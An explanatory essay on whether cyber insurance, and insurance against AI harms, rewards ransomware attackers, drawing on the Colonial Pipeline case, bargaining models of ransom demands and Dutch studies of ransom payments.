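# Can insurance against AI harms reward the attackers who cause them?

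## How insurance can end up paying an attacker

Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks on computer systems. Insurers first sold it in the 1990s, mostly to companies that feared claims over leaked personal data, and later extended it to ransoms paid to hackers. Critics object that covering ransoms gives criminals money and a reason to attack again. Insurers have since begun to cover losses that involve artificial intelligence (AI), and the same objection applies. An attacker can steal an AI model and demand money for its return, or make a business of defeating its safeguards, and the company harmed may be insured.

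Criticism of cyber insurance reached a wide public with the attack on Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast of the United States. On 7 May 2021 an employee found a ransom note from DarkSide, a criminal group that probably operated out of Russia. Fearing that the hackers might take physical control of the pipeline, the company shut the whole line for five days, and drivers queued for petrol. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Supplemental Memo on Committee's Investigation into Ransomware* (2021) reports that DarkSide demanded $4.8 million and that a timer on the screen counted down until the price would double. Colonial paid $4.4 million in bitcoin on 8 May.

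Colonial was also insured. Cohn (2021) reported for Reuters in the week after the attack that the company had at least $15 million of cover from insurers including AXA XL and Beazley, both at Lloyd's of London. Colonial later confirmed to the House committee that the policy covered the ransom. A security executive who worked on the recovery told Congress that Colonial's backups would have been enough to restore its systems, according to Nextgov's *Colonial Pipeline CEO talks ransom with lawmakers* (2021). Colonial had nonetheless paid the criminals within a day, and its insurers bore the cost. The Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, but the price had fallen and they were worth only about $2.3 million by then.

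Within two weeks of the attack, Beecroft (2021) complained in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, that it was already accepted wisdom that insurance had fuelled ransomware. He thought insurers were an unlikely scapegoat because, in one survey, only a third of American organisations had a dedicated cyber policy.

The Colonial case is poor proof that insurance caused a ransom payment. Ayers reports in *Insurance cover for ransom payment 'wasn't even in the forefront'* that Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the House that insurance "wasn't even in the forefront of my mind". He had every reason to say this to lawmakers who disliked the payment, but his account of the first day is plausible. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs a month after the attack that a victim needs days to find out what the hackers have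 damaged and whether the backups work (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). A company that moves 100 million gallons of fuel a day could probably have found $4.4 million without a policy. The meat processor JBS paid hackers $11 million a few weeks later, and the House committee's memo mentions no cyber policy there, though it does mention policies at Colonial and at a third victim, the insurer CNA.

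### What the hackers sell

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a secret key, which the hackers offer to sell. Since about 2019, many groups have also copied the data before encrypting it, a step known as data exfiltration, and threatened to publish it unless the victim pays. DarkSide took nearly 100 gigabytes from Colonial in two hours before it encrypted anything. Some groups now only steal data and skip the encryption. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses "ransomware" for both kinds of extortion.

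A ransomware victim with good backups can recover without the decryption key, but backups don't stop hackers from publishing stolen data. A victim that pays to prevent publication gets only a promise. When CNA asked how it would know that the hackers had deleted its data, they replied that they would tell it. JBS had most of its plants running when it paid, and it gave protecting its data as one of its reasons, but it never received the proof of deletion that its attackers had promised.

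### What the policy pays for

According to MacColl and colleagues, a typical cyber policy pays for the ransom, the outside specialists who handle the attack, the business lost while systems are down, and claims by others harmed by the attack. Insurers also supply many of the specialists, including investigators, lawyers and people who negotiate with the hackers. Smaller companies often buy the policy largely for that help.

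Insurance lawyers classify these promises by whose loss the insurer covers. The policyholder is the "first party" to the contract, the insurer is the second, and anyone else is a third. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as lost sales, the cost of recovering data, or a ransom. Liability cover, or third-party cover, pays what the policyholder owes to others. If hackers publish a hospital's records and the patients sue, the hospital's liability cover pays the patients and usually the hospital's lawyers.

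That division puts ransoms and lost sales under one heading, but covering them has opposite effects on an extortionist. Ransom cover reimburses a payment to the extortionist. Refusal cover pays for the losses a victim suffers by not paying, chiefly rebuilding systems and the business lost in the meantime. No policy has a clause headed "refusal cover", and the same clauses pay victims who give in and still lose a week's trade, as Colonial did. The term describes how the money affects a victim's decision whether to hold out.

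Suppose hackers demand $1 million from a firm that would lose $3 million in sales and rebuilding costs if it refused. Apart from the deductible, the first part of any loss, which the firm bears itself, a firm whose policy covers only ransoms would lose nothing by paying and $3 million by refusing. If the policy covers only the losses from refusing, the firm would lose $1 million by paying and nothing by refusing. Most cyber policies cover both, up to limits that differ from clause to clause, so knowing only that a victim is insured is little help in predicting whether it will pay.

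### Moral hazard, inside the contract and outside it

Economists have long worried that insurance makes people careless, a problem called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study of insurance for the companies that build the most advanced AI, defines it as the weaker incentive to take care once an insurer carries the risk. A driver with full cover, for example, has less to lose from a dented car and may park less carefully. The hackers reached Colonial through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. A company might leave such a gap open if someone else would pay for the consequences, though nothing suggests that Colonial left it open for that reason.

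Insurers' well-tried remedies are deductibles, higher premiums for careless customers, inspections, and refusing to pay policyholders who break the terms. All of these influence the policyholder's behavior.

*Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds* (Siegelman and Parchomovsky, 2020) gives the name third-party moral hazard to cases in which one person's insurance changes the behaviour of someone outside the contract. Its opening example is a dashboard-camera video, apparently from Britain, in which a man rams a motorcycle backwards into a slowly approaching car, beats his head against the windscreen and falls down groaning, while an accomplice films and accuses the driver. Both men run away when she tells them she has recorded everything. British law requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so anyone injured by a car can expect to find an insurer with money, even if the driver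 is poor. The driver's insurance gave the motorcyclist a reason to stage the collision, although it had not made her any less careful.

The same hazard can arise without fraud. A kidnapper deceives nobody and may still respond to insurance. An owner who burns down his own warehouse for the insurance does commit fraud, but the case falls outside the definition because he is the policyholder. The summary of *Third Party Moral Hazard and the Problem of Insurance Externalities* (Parchomovsky and Siegelman, 2021) uses kidnap insurance to illustrate both hazards. The insurance may make policyholders less careful, and it may make kidnappers keener if they expect larger ransoms. Siegelman told readers of the 2020 draft that kidnapping was the example "everyone's obsessed with" and, in his view, the least important one. It is the closest example to ransomware, though, because in both crimes the victim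 pays to end a harm that the criminal deliberately started.

Third-party moral hazard is harder to control because the insurer has no contract with the person whose conduct it wants to change. Siegelman and Parchomovsky point out that the size of a deductible does not directly concern a kidnapper. Precautions also work differently when the danger is a person. A hurricane strikes regardless of how well people have built, but a kidnapper who meets a high wall may go next door, so the wall protects its owner but does little for the neighbourhood.

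Insurance may not always favour the wrongdoer. Baharad (2025), in *Deterrence by Insurance*, describes settings in which insurance prompts outsiders to act against the policyholder's carelessness. Siegelman and Parchomovsky concede that the evidence that kidnap insurance causes kidnappings is not robust by the standards of modern social science. They established a mechanism to look for, and the size of its effect may vary greatly between kinds of insurance.

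### The routes by which cover could help an attacker

Ransom cover is the most obvious way insurance could reward attackers, because it is the only cover whose ordinary purpose is to replace money that has gone to them. It could raise an attacker's income in two ways. Victims might pay more often, because paying no longer costs them much. Those who pay might also pay more, because the insurer's money lets them meet demands they couldn't otherwise afford. If a hacker attacks 100 victims and 40 pay instead of 30, his income rises by a third. It rises by the same amount if the number who pay stays the same but the average ransom goes from $300,000 to $400,000. Calls to ban ransom insurance rest mostly on these two fears.

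Other parts of the policy can also encourage payment. Critics quoted by MacColl and colleagues say that insurers reimburse ransoms readily because a ransom often looks cheaper than rebuilding a network or meeting claims over stolen data. If they are right, an insurer that has promised refusal cover and liability cover has its own motive to see the ransom paid, since payment might spare it both bills. Insurers may not act on that motive, but removing ransom cover from a policy would not by itself make them indifferent to whether the ransom is paid.

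If insured victims pay more often or pay more, attackers have a reason to look for them. Siegelman and Parchomovsky cite a peace group's account of reports that Colombian guerrillas sometimes checked the names of people they had detained on a laptop, to learn what they were worth and whether they had kidnap insurance. In the previous two routes, a hacker can profit from a victim's policy without knowing that it exists, but here he needs some way to find out who is insured. Targeting insured victims also doesn't necessarily increase total crime. If the same number of attacks shifts towards insured firms, policyholders are worse off and everyone else is safer.

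Insurance can help an attacker even if the insurer pays him nothing. A firm that expects its insurer to pay for the cleanup may put off closing old accounts and testing backups, which gives a hacker an easier way in and leaves the firm with fewer alternatives to paying him. Any kind of cover can create this moral hazard, including refusal cover, which complicates the argument that refusal cover is harmless.

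Liability cover normally pays the people an attack has injured, not the attacker. If a thief uses a company's AI system to defraud pensioners, the company's liability insurer may have to compensate the pensioners but owes the thief nothing. The same policy against AI harms can therefore reward an attacker under one clause and not under another. The exception is someone who helped cause the harm, or invented it, and claims as one of the injured. Such a person only has to pass as a victim and, unlike an extortionist, doesn't need anyone to give in to a threat. People in general may also claim more readily when they know the defendant is insured, which is called claimant hazard.

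## How cover changes the ransom an attacker can demand

The firm in the earlier example faced a fixed demand for $1 million, but real attackers choose the demand and may ask an insured victim for a different sum. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, works out what a calculating attacker would demand. He finds that ransom cover raises the demand and refusal cover lowers it, so a policy's effect depends on how much of each it provides.

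### The most a victim will pay

Four amounts matter once the attacker is inside the network:

- b is the harm the firm suffers if it refuses to pay, including lost business, fines for leaked personal data and damage to its reputation.
- M_r is what the insurer pays the firm if the firm pays the ransom (ransom cover).
- M_b is what the insurer pays the firm if it refuses (refusal cover). Perdikakis counts help in kind here too, such as specialists who restore the systems or lawyers who get a fine reduced.
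- s is what the attacker earns if there is no deal, mostly by selling the stolen data. Economists call this his outside option.

The attacker names a ransom r, once, and the firm takes it or leaves it. A firm that pays loses r and gets M_r back. A firm that refuses loses b and gets M_b back. So it pays if

r − M_r ≤ b − M_b

Moving M_r to the other side shows that the firm will pay at most b + M_r − M_b. An attacker who knows these amounts will demand exactly that, provided it is at least as much as he could get for the data. Perdikakis writes his best demand as

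r = max(b + M_r − M_b, s)

If s is the larger of the two, the firm turns the demand down and the attacker sells the data.

Suppose refusing to pay the ransom would cost a firm $5 million and the stolen data would sell for $500,000. The table shows the result for four policies, in millions of dollars and before the premium.

| Policy | M_r | M_b | Ransom | Insurer's share | Firm's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
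| No cover | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ransom cover only | 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Equal cover for both | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Full refusal cover, small ransom cover | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The firm that bought only ransom cover has wasted its premium. It pays $7 million and gets $2 million back, which leaves it as badly off as the firm with no insurance, and the insurer's $2 million goes to the attacker. This holds for any amount of ransom cover, because the firm's own loss is always b − M_b, which doesn't depend on the ransom cover, M_r.

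With equal cover, the effects of the two clauses cancel out. The attacker gets the same $5 million as he would from an uninsured firm, though the insurer now pays part of it. In the last row, the firm would lose nothing by refusing, so it will pay only what the insurer reimburses, and the attacker gets a tenth of what he would otherwise have got.

### Why the insurer pays a small ransom

The policy in the last row covers a ransom as well as refusal because paying the ransom costs the insurer less than a refusal would. Without ransom cover, the firm would refuse every demand, the attacker would sell the data for $500,000, and the insurer would owe the firm $5 million. Covering a $500,000 ransom gives the attacker as much as he would get from selling the data and saves the insurer $4.5 million. Perdikakis describes this as "bribing" the attacker just enough.

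In this model, critics of cyber insurance are right that an insurer facing a large bill for refusal would prefer that the ransom be paid. But the attacker gains nothing from that preference, since he would have earned the same $500,000 anyway. Refusal cover can get the victim a better offer without paying out, as a strike fund can for a union.

Cover can be cheap. Suppose one attack in ten succeeds and the insurer expects to pay a $500,000 ransom when one does. If insurers compete, they charge no more than their average payout, which is $50,000. For that price the firm gets a promise of $5 million, which the insurer doesn't expect to have to pay. A monopolist would charge over $500,000, the firm's average loss without cover, because a cautious firm would pay extra to be rid of the risk. The ransom is $500,000 either way, and competition only affects whether the firm or the insurer keeps the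 savings.

Fewer people might also take up the crime. An attacker who succeeds one time in ten expects $500,000 per attempt against uninsured firms and $50,000 against firms with the best policy. If each attempt costs him $100,000, he has no reason to attack firms with that policy. Perdikakis extends the model to include the decision whether to attack and finds that the best policy stays the same.

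He also considers bargaining in which the two sides split the difference between the most the firm will pay and the least the attacker will take. An uninsured firm then pays a ransom of $2.75 million instead of $5 million. Adding $2 million of ransom cover alone raises the ransom to $3.75 million, so the attacker now gets only half of the insurer's money and the firm keeps the other half. Full refusal cover with $500,000 of ransom cover still brings the ransom down to $500,000.

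No insurance policy can push the ransom below the attacker's outside option, meaning what they could get without a deal with the victim. If a competitor would pay $4 million for the stolen files, the attacker will not accept less than that from the victim. If another buyer would pay more for the files than the harm they could cause the victim, the attacker and victim will not reach a deal, and insurance does not change what the attacker earns.

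### When the attacker cannot see the policy

So far the attacker has known the terms of the policy. Perdikakis assumes that the attacker finds them on the victim's network after breaking in. Security specialists advise firms to keep their policies where intruders won't find them, so Perdikakis also works out what happens when the attacker has to guess the terms.

If attackers generally believe that firms have full refusal cover and $3 million of ransom cover, the formula gives a demand of $3 million. An insurer can't lower that demand by writing its policies differently, because attackers won't read them. If it offered only $500,000 of ransom cover, its customers would still face demands for $3 million, refuse them, and claim $5 million each. Covering the $3 million ransom is cheaper, so the insurer does that, and the attackers' belief turns out to be correct.

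The same reasoning would have worked if they had guessed $1 million or $4 million. Any ransom between $500,000 and $5 million can persist, because insurers cover what attackers demand and attackers base their demands on what they think insurers cover. The range ends at $5 million because above that the insurer would rather cover the losses from refusing to pay.

If the attacker can see the policy, an insurer can lower the ransom demand just by cutting ransom cover from $3 million to $500,000. Perdikakis compares this insurer to a player who moves first and commits to that move. The same cut does not change the demand if the policy is hidden.

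The highest sustainable ransom falls in proportion to the chance that attackers find the policy. If they find it with probability k, the ceiling is ks + (1 − k)b, where b is the ceiling if they never find it and s is the ceiling if they always do. With b at $5 million and s at $500,000, a 50% chance of discovery lowers the ceiling to $2.75 million, and a 90% chance lowers it to $950,000.

Insurers may not mind high ransoms. When cover is hidden, a monopolist's expected profit rises with the ransom, because firms that fear a larger demand will pay a larger premium. Perdikakis says the insurer and the attackers are in effect playing a coordination game at the firms' expense. He proves this only for a monopolist, but the cyber insurance market has competing insurers, so his result is better evidence that insurers have an incentive to tolerate high ransoms than that they do so.

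Even so, attackers never do better here than they would against uninsured firms, which pay the full $5 million. This would be a fairly complete defence of cyber insurance if every victim could raise $5 million.

The advice to hide the policy makes sense if it is mostly ransom cover, but the formula also implies that a firm with generous refusal cover and very little ransom cover would want the attacker to read it. Perdikakis recommends that insurers write contracts that firms can show to attackers as proof that they can afford to refuse, though an attacker may not believe the document.

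### Victims who are short of cash

A firm may be willing to pay a $5 million ransom but unable to raise that much in a few days. Suppose it can raise only $1 million. If it has no insurance, an attacker who knows this will demand $1 million, which is still more than the $500,000 he could get by selling the data. The shortage of cash, or liquidity constraint, keeps the firm from paying more. But a firm that could raise only $300,000 could not match the data's sale price, so the attacker would sell the data and the firm would suffer the full $5 million of harm.

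Ransom cover increases the amount a firm can raise, but an attacker who can read the policy doesn't gain from this. The insurer still offers full refusal cover and $500,000 of ransom cover, and the ransom is still $500,000, half of what the same firm would have paid if it were uninsured.

If an attacker can't read the firm's policy, the ransom depends on how much cover he expects the firm to have. Attackers who expect $3 million of ransom cover demand $3 million. Insurers provide that cover for the reasons given above, so the attacker collects $3 million from a firm that could once have paid only $1 million.

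When attackers can see the policy, the insurer sets the ransom through the clauses it chooses, and it has every reason to keep the ransom low. When the policy is hidden, the ransom depends on what attackers expect, and the victim's own funds no longer limit those expectations. Attackers gain whenever the ransom cover they expect, and get, exceeds what the firm could have raised alone. If they expected $700,000, they would earn less than the $1 million an uninsured firm pays. Perdikakis concludes that ransom cover should not exceed what the firm could pay by itself, a rule that insurers or regulators could apply as a cap.

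Firms can end up worse off too, including those that never bought a policy. An attacker who cannot tell which firms are insured demands $3 million from all of them. An uninsured firm with only $1 million cannot pay, so it loses $5 million instead of the $1 million it would have lost if insurance did not exist. The threat of that larger loss also lets a monopoly insurer charge its customers more.

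This last result depends heavily on the rule that the attacker makes one demand and walks away. A firm with $1 million would surely offer it, and an attacker who could get only $500,000 for the data ought to accept. Perdikakis uses such counteroffers to dismiss another set of outcomes, in which attackers ask for more than $5 million and every firm refuses. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) presents a separate model that allows counteroffers. In that model, an attacker who wants to be paid has to consider them, and the most he can get is the lower of what the data are worth to the victim and what the victim can pay. With the numbers used here, that limit is $1 million for the uninsured firm and $4 million for a firm with $3 million of ransom cover. Bargaining would probably let the uninsured firm reach a deal, but ransom cover would still raise what an insured firm short of cash can be made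 to pay.

### One limit for every loss

Perdikakis's most optimistic results depend on the insurer choosing the cover for a ransom (M_r) separately from the cover for lost business (M_b). Balasubramanian's *Insurance against Ransomware* (2021) models a policy with a single amount of cover for both. According to Perdikakis, insurance in that model always leads to higher ransom demands and more active hackers.

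The formula shows why the two economists disagree. If the policy pays the same amount whatever the firm decides, M_r and M_b are equal and cancel out, so the firm is no more willing to refuse than before, but it can pay more. A firm with $1 million in cash and an undivided limit of $2 million can pay $3 million, and it is still willing to pay up to $5 million. The attacker will ask for $3 million, and this time it doesn't help the firm if he has read the policy. Perdikakis therefore recommends that insurers keep separate limits for ransoms and for interruption.

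*Pre-Analysis Plan for Insurance Sophistication and the Threat of Attack* (Breig, Mezzetti and Vakhitova, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment in Australia designed around the same shortage of cash. Participants play in groups of three, with one attacker and two targets. Each target starts with a random budget of $1 to $24 and owns data worth $36 to it but only $6 to the attacker. The attacker hits one target and demands between $6 and $36. He knows whether insurance was on sale in that round, but not the victim's budget or whether the victim bought insurance. A victim whose budget is below the demand cannot pay. Everyone plays 25 rounds with changing partners and roles, and one randomly chosen round determines what participants are paid.

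The experimenters sell two kinds of insurance in separate sessions. "Naive" insurance raises an attacked buyer's budget to $36, the full value of the data, and only targets with at least $18 can afford it. "Sophisticated" insurance raises the budget to $18 and is open to targets with $9 to $17. The names refer to the predicted effect on the group's total earnings.

The predictions are easy to check by hand. Without insurance, an attacker earns the most by demanding about $15, which victims with 10 of the 24 possible budgets can pay. If everyone who can buy naive insurance does, he earns the most by demanding $36. Victims with only 7 of the 24 budgets can pay that, but they pay everything the data are worth to them. Victims with $15 to $17, who could have met the lower demand, now lose their data. With sophisticated insurance, he demands $18, and victims with 16 of the 24 budgets can pay.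 The demand rises by $3, as Breig and colleagues predict in their plan, but victims are still better off on average because more of them recover their data.

The attacker gains from both kinds of insurance. Counting the $6 he gets when nobody pays, he averages $9.75 per round without insurance, $14.75 with the naive kind and $14 with the sophisticated kind. Sophisticated cover in this experiment therefore helps both victims and attackers, and a government worried about future attacks might not want it. The experiment also leaves out dedicated cover for victims who refuse to pay, which is the part of insurance that helps victims most in Perdikakis's model. Buyers have the same topped-up budget whether or not they pay the ransom, which is Balasubramanian's undivided limit, so the experiment cannot show whether dedicated refusal cover would lower demands.

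No results appear to have been published. The registry entry, *Insurance Sophistication and the Threat of Attack* (2024), lists the data as collected by 8 March 2024, but it listed no paper or public data when last updated in December 2025. The plan mentions a May 2023 pilot of the naive treatment with 12 people, which the team used to estimate how many participants it needed. In April 2025 the same three researchers registered a second experiment, *Policies for Cybersecurity* (2025), which compares sophisticated insurance with blocking ransom payments and with compensating victims. Compensation is the closest of these to refusal cover, since the money goes to people who didn't get their data back.

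### Why people in the trade disagree

In *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) focus more on the victim's decision to pay than on the size of the demand. They interviewed 65 professionals who worked on cyber insurance, security or ransomware, and used the answers to classify the ways insurance can encourage or discourage payment. Reimbursing the ransom encourages payment, but as Perdikakis notes in citing the study, covering incident response and the costs of refusing should discourage it.

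The professionals were divided on whether insured victims pay more often. According to the Geneva Association's summary in *The Geneva Papers* (2023), some thought paying was the fastest and cheapest way to recover, while others thought it saved little and took time. Cartwright and colleagues reconcile these views by considering the attack's severity. Insured victims were more likely to pay in severe attacks, with long interruption or stolen sensitive data. They also found that insured businesses had much stronger security, which ought to make severe attacks on them rarer.

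This is more consistent with the bargaining arithmetic than it may seem. In Perdikakis's model, the insurer knows in advance how much harm an attack could do and covers all of it, but an actual policy has a limit. Suppose a firm has the best policy in the table, with $5 million of refusal cover and $500,000 of ransom cover, and an attack threatens $12 million of harm. The firm is willing to pay up to $7.5 million, because refusing would leave it with $7 million of uncovered losses. An uninsured firm would be willing to pay up to $12 million, but it may not have the money. In a severe attack, an insured firm can therefore have a strong reason to pay as well as its insurer's help in paying.

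The interviews can't show how large the effect is, because they record what experienced people believe, not what a sample of victims did. They do suggest that if people are asked whether insurance makes victims pay, without being asked how much harm the attacker has threatened, they will give contradictory answers that all reflect something real.

### What the bargaining model holds fixed

Perdikakis fixes the chance that an attack succeeds and assumes that attackers are as likely to hit an uninsured firm as an insured one. He acknowledges that insurance could raise that chance, because attackers might seek out insured victims, or lower it, because insurers might help their customers keep attackers out. His extension lets attackers quit the business but not pick insured targets.

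Li and Liao (2025), in *To insure or not to insure*, instead let the attacker decide how often to attack. In their model, an insured organisation spends less on security, so attacks on it succeed more often. The attacker's best plan is to threaten the organisation just enough to make it buy insurance, since further attacks would push it into improving its defences. This requires an attacker who can control the overall level of threat the organisation faces. A gang that shares the market with dozens of others can't do that, and would have little reason to hold back for their sake.

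Perdikakis leaves out the victim's own carelessness to isolate the bargaining, but carelessness also affects the bargaining. If untested backups raise the harm of refusing to pay from $5 million to $8 million and the policy's limits stay the same, the ransom rises from $500,000 to $3.5 million. Refusal cover therefore keeps ransoms low only if someone keeps the harm it has to cover from growing.

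He also treats each attack in isolation. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* models many firms over many periods, and a firm that pays encourages later attacks on itself and others. That makes the $500,000 bribe look less harmless. An insurer with thousands of policyholders might do better to bear the $5 million cost of an occasional refusal if attackers learned that its customers don't pay. A small insurer probably wouldn't, because most of the benefit would go to firms insured elsewhere.

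Two further assumptions favour refusal cover. Perdikakis applies the shortage of cash only to the ransom, but a firm that refuses also has to survive until the insurer's money arrives. If the claim for lost business takes months and the company runs out of money in weeks, a promise of $5 million may not make it much more willing to refuse. He also assumes that the firm and the attacker agree on how much harm refusal would do. Attackers read their victims' financial statements to estimate this, but on the first day of an attack even the victim often doesn't know the figure.

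The assumption that attackers keep their word is different, because dropping it lowers ransoms for all victims, insured or not. Perdikakis assumes that a firm that pays suffers none of the harm it paid to avoid, and he points to evidence that the large gangs care about their reputations. But CNA's attackers could offer only their word that they had deleted its data. A victim who thinks its data will probably be published anyway will pay less to prevent it.

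Perdikakis makes predictions that payment records could contradict. If victims have enough cash, insured and uninsured firms should pay ransoms equally often, and the uninsured should pay larger ones. If many victims are short of cash and attackers are guessing about their cover, insured firms could pay more often and pay larger ransoms. Dutch records of ransom payments can be used to check these predictions.

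## Whether insured victims pay more often, and pay more

In the Dutch records, insured victims paid ransoms nearly twice as often as uninsured ones, and their payments were about five times as large. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Economics*, took the cases from police files for 2019 to 2022 and from an incident response company, which investigates break-ins, restores systems and can negotiate with the hackers. They removed failed attacks, attacks on private individuals and duplicates, which left 481 attacks on organisations. In 430 of these they could establish what the victim had paid, if anything.

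Of the 430 victims, 121 paid, for a total of €50.4 million. The median payment was €35,000, but some very large ransoms raised the average to €431,000. For 382 victims, the researchers knew whether the victim had insurance that covered ransomware.

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 75 | 307 |
| Victims who paid | 33 | 75 |
| Share who paid | 44% | 24% |
| Average payment | €708,105 | €133,016 |
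| Total paid | €23.4 million | €10.0 million |

Counting the refusals, attackers collected about €312,000 per insured victim and €32,000 per uninsured one.

The raw comparison depends heavily on about a dozen victims whose insurance status was unknown, who paid €17 million of the €50.4 million. If all of them were uninsured, the average uninsured payment would exceed €300,000, and insured victims would have paid a little over twice as much instead of five times as much. If all of them were insured, insured victims would have paid about seven times as much.

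### Two decisions, two estimates

Nearly three-quarters of the victims paid nothing, and a single average would mix the decision to pay with the size of the payment. Meurs and colleagues therefore used a hurdle model, which separately estimates each victim's chance of paying and, among victims who paid, the amount. Both estimates hold constant the victim's revenue, the state of its backups, whether the hackers had copied its data, the year, and whether the case came from the police, the response firm or both.

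Insurance had no detectable effect on the chance of paying. The coefficient was slightly negative, at −0.23, with a p-value of 0.61, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about six times in ten. But the standard error is 0.45, so an insured victim's odds of paying could plausibly be anywhere from a third of a comparable uninsured victim's to nearly double. A firm that would pay 24% of the time without insurance might pay anywhere from about 9% to 38% of the time with it. With only 75 insured victims, Meurs and colleagues could easily have missed an effect large enough for a gang to notice in its income.

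Among victims who paid, insured ones paid about 2.8 times as much as comparable uninsured ones, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.9 times. The multiplier is e^1.03, because the model works with logarithms and the coefficient on insurance was 1.03 (p < 0.001). The pattern was similar when attackers had copied data. Payments were about 4.4 times as large, but there was no detectable effect on whether victims paid.

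If insurance itself causes the larger payments, attackers profit from it even though insured victims pay no more often, because the same number of payments brings in 2.8 times as much money.

### Where the gap in payment rates went

Insured victims paid 44% of the time and uninsured victims 24%, but this raw gap probably disappears mainly because of the response firm. Its clients paid 52% of the time, while victims who had only gone to the police paid 21% of the time. Meurs and colleagues do not report how many insured victims were clients of the firm. If three-quarters of insured victims and a tenth of uninsured ones used it, and insurance itself made no difference, the two groups would have paid 44% and 24% of the time, as observed. Insurers do supply response firms as part of the policy, though the real split may have been less uneven, since backups and other differences also matter.

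Whether the adjustment is right depends on why the firm's clients pay more. If victims call a response firm because the attack is bad and they are already thinking of paying, comparing its insured clients with its uninsured ones is fair. But the firm may also make paying easier, because it knows how to reach the hackers, bargain with them and check that a decryption key works. If a victim has that help only because it bought a policy, adjusting for the firm removes part of the effect of insurance. The p-value of 0.61 would then apply only to whether a policy matters among victims who get the same help.

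Adjusting for backups could hide a way that insurance reduces payments. Only 11% of victims with fully recoverable backups paid, compared with 27% of those with none. By 2021, according to MacColl and colleagues, insurers were asking nearly all customers for off-site backups before they would cover ransomware. An insurer that gets a firm to keep working backups has probably made it less likely to pay, but a comparison of firms with equal backups leaves out that effect.

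*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) splits a ransomware case into six stages: whether the attacker is open to negotiating, whether the victim negotiates, whether the attacker offers a discount, how large it is, whether the victim pays, and what happens afterwards. Insurance again had no detectable effect on whether victims paid (coefficient 0.14, p = 0.83), nor on whether they negotiated or received a discount.

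The 2025 study is not an independent second test, because it uses the same 525 police reports and 116 response-firm cases, which again merge into 481 attacks. Its payment estimate also holds constant whether the victim negotiated and whether it got a discount, both of which an insurance policy might influence. The study adds 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 ransomware groups, but the researchers had no information on whether those victims were insured.

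In the 2025 study, victims who had a response firm were much more likely to negotiate, and victims who negotiated were much more likely to pay. Once Meurs and colleagues took negotiation into account, they found no further link between having a firm and paying. This fits the idea that response firms draw victims into talks that end in a deal, but the pattern could also arise because victims who intend to make a deal have the most reason to hire a firm.

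### Why the insured pay larger sums

Insured victims in the 2025 study got discounts about 22% smaller in euros (a coefficient of −0.11 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). If a gang demanded €1 million and would take €500,000 off for an uninsured firm, it would take about €390,000 off for a comparable insured one. The insured firm would pay about €610,000 instead of €500,000, which is about a fifth more. Smaller discounts could fully explain why insured victims paid 2.8 times as much only if attackers usually took nearly 90% off their opening demand. In the transcripts, three of the most active groups, Akira, REvil and Conti, gave average discounts of about 20% to 40%.

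The rest of the gap must come from higher opening demands or from differences between the firms. Neither Dutch study estimates how insurance affects the opening demand, although press coverage suggested that Meurs had. Meurs, a Dutch police officer, defended a doctoral thesis in January 2025, according to University of Twente's *Ransomware* (2025). TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance*, which covered the thesis, reported that the demand generally rises 2.8 times when hackers find a policy. In the 2023 paper, 2.8 is the ratio of insured victims' payments to uninsured victims' payments. The researchers recorded whether a victim had insurance, not whether the attacker knew about it.

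The University of Twente's earlier announcement, *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware*, correctly described the result as higher ransom payments. The Record's *Who pays, and why* also reported that insurance was associated with larger payments but not necessarily with a decision to pay. Confusing payments with demands matters because a higher demand would be evidence that attackers base their price on the victim's insurance policy. A higher payment could also come from weaker bargaining or from a victim with more to lose.

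Comparisons of average payments can mislead, as the figures on backups show. Among victims who paid a ransom, those with fully recoverable backups paid an average of €1.5 million, while those with no backups paid about €51,000. Meurs and colleagues suggest that companies with valuable data are more likely to keep backups and also have more reason to pay. After adjustment, the difference between the two groups was no longer distinguishable from zero. The difference between insured and uninsured victims remained after the same adjustment, which is some evidence that insurance itself has an effect, but the adjustment covers only what the researchers could measure.

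Larger organisations are much more likely to have cyber insurance, at least in the British government survey that MacColl and colleagues cite. Meurs and colleagues could measure victims' size, but only roughly. They took each victim's revenue from commercial databases, which contain errors but have the advantage that hackers use them too. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much cash a firm could raise in a week.

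The researchers had less information on what the data were worth. The regression includes whether hackers copied data, but not whether the files were medical records or old invoices. It also leaves out the victim's industry, which the researchers had recorded, so a clinic and a builder's merchant with the same revenue count as alike. If firms that hold sensitive records or depend heavily on computers buy more insurance, insured victims would pay larger ransoms even if insurance had no effect. The 2025 paper offers dependence on computers as one explanation for the higher payments.

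Refusal cover could also raise the average payment without anyone paying more. If five uninsured victims each paid €20,000 and another five each paid €200,000, the average would be €110,000. If cover for lost business had allowed the first five to refuse, the average among those who still paid would be €200,000. Attackers would have earned less in total, but an analyst looking only at payers would associate insurance with larger ransoms. This cannot be the whole explanation in the Netherlands, because insured victims there did not clearly pay less often. However, refusal cover might have led some victims to refuse while ransom cover led others to pay.

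### How the results fit the bargaining model

In bargaining theory, insured victims can pay more without paying more often. Perdikakis calls the 2023 study a first attempt to examine the question with data. The Dutch payments contradict his prediction that, among firms with plenty of cash, the uninsured pay more. They are compatible with his prediction for firms that are short of cash and whose attackers have to guess their insurance cover.

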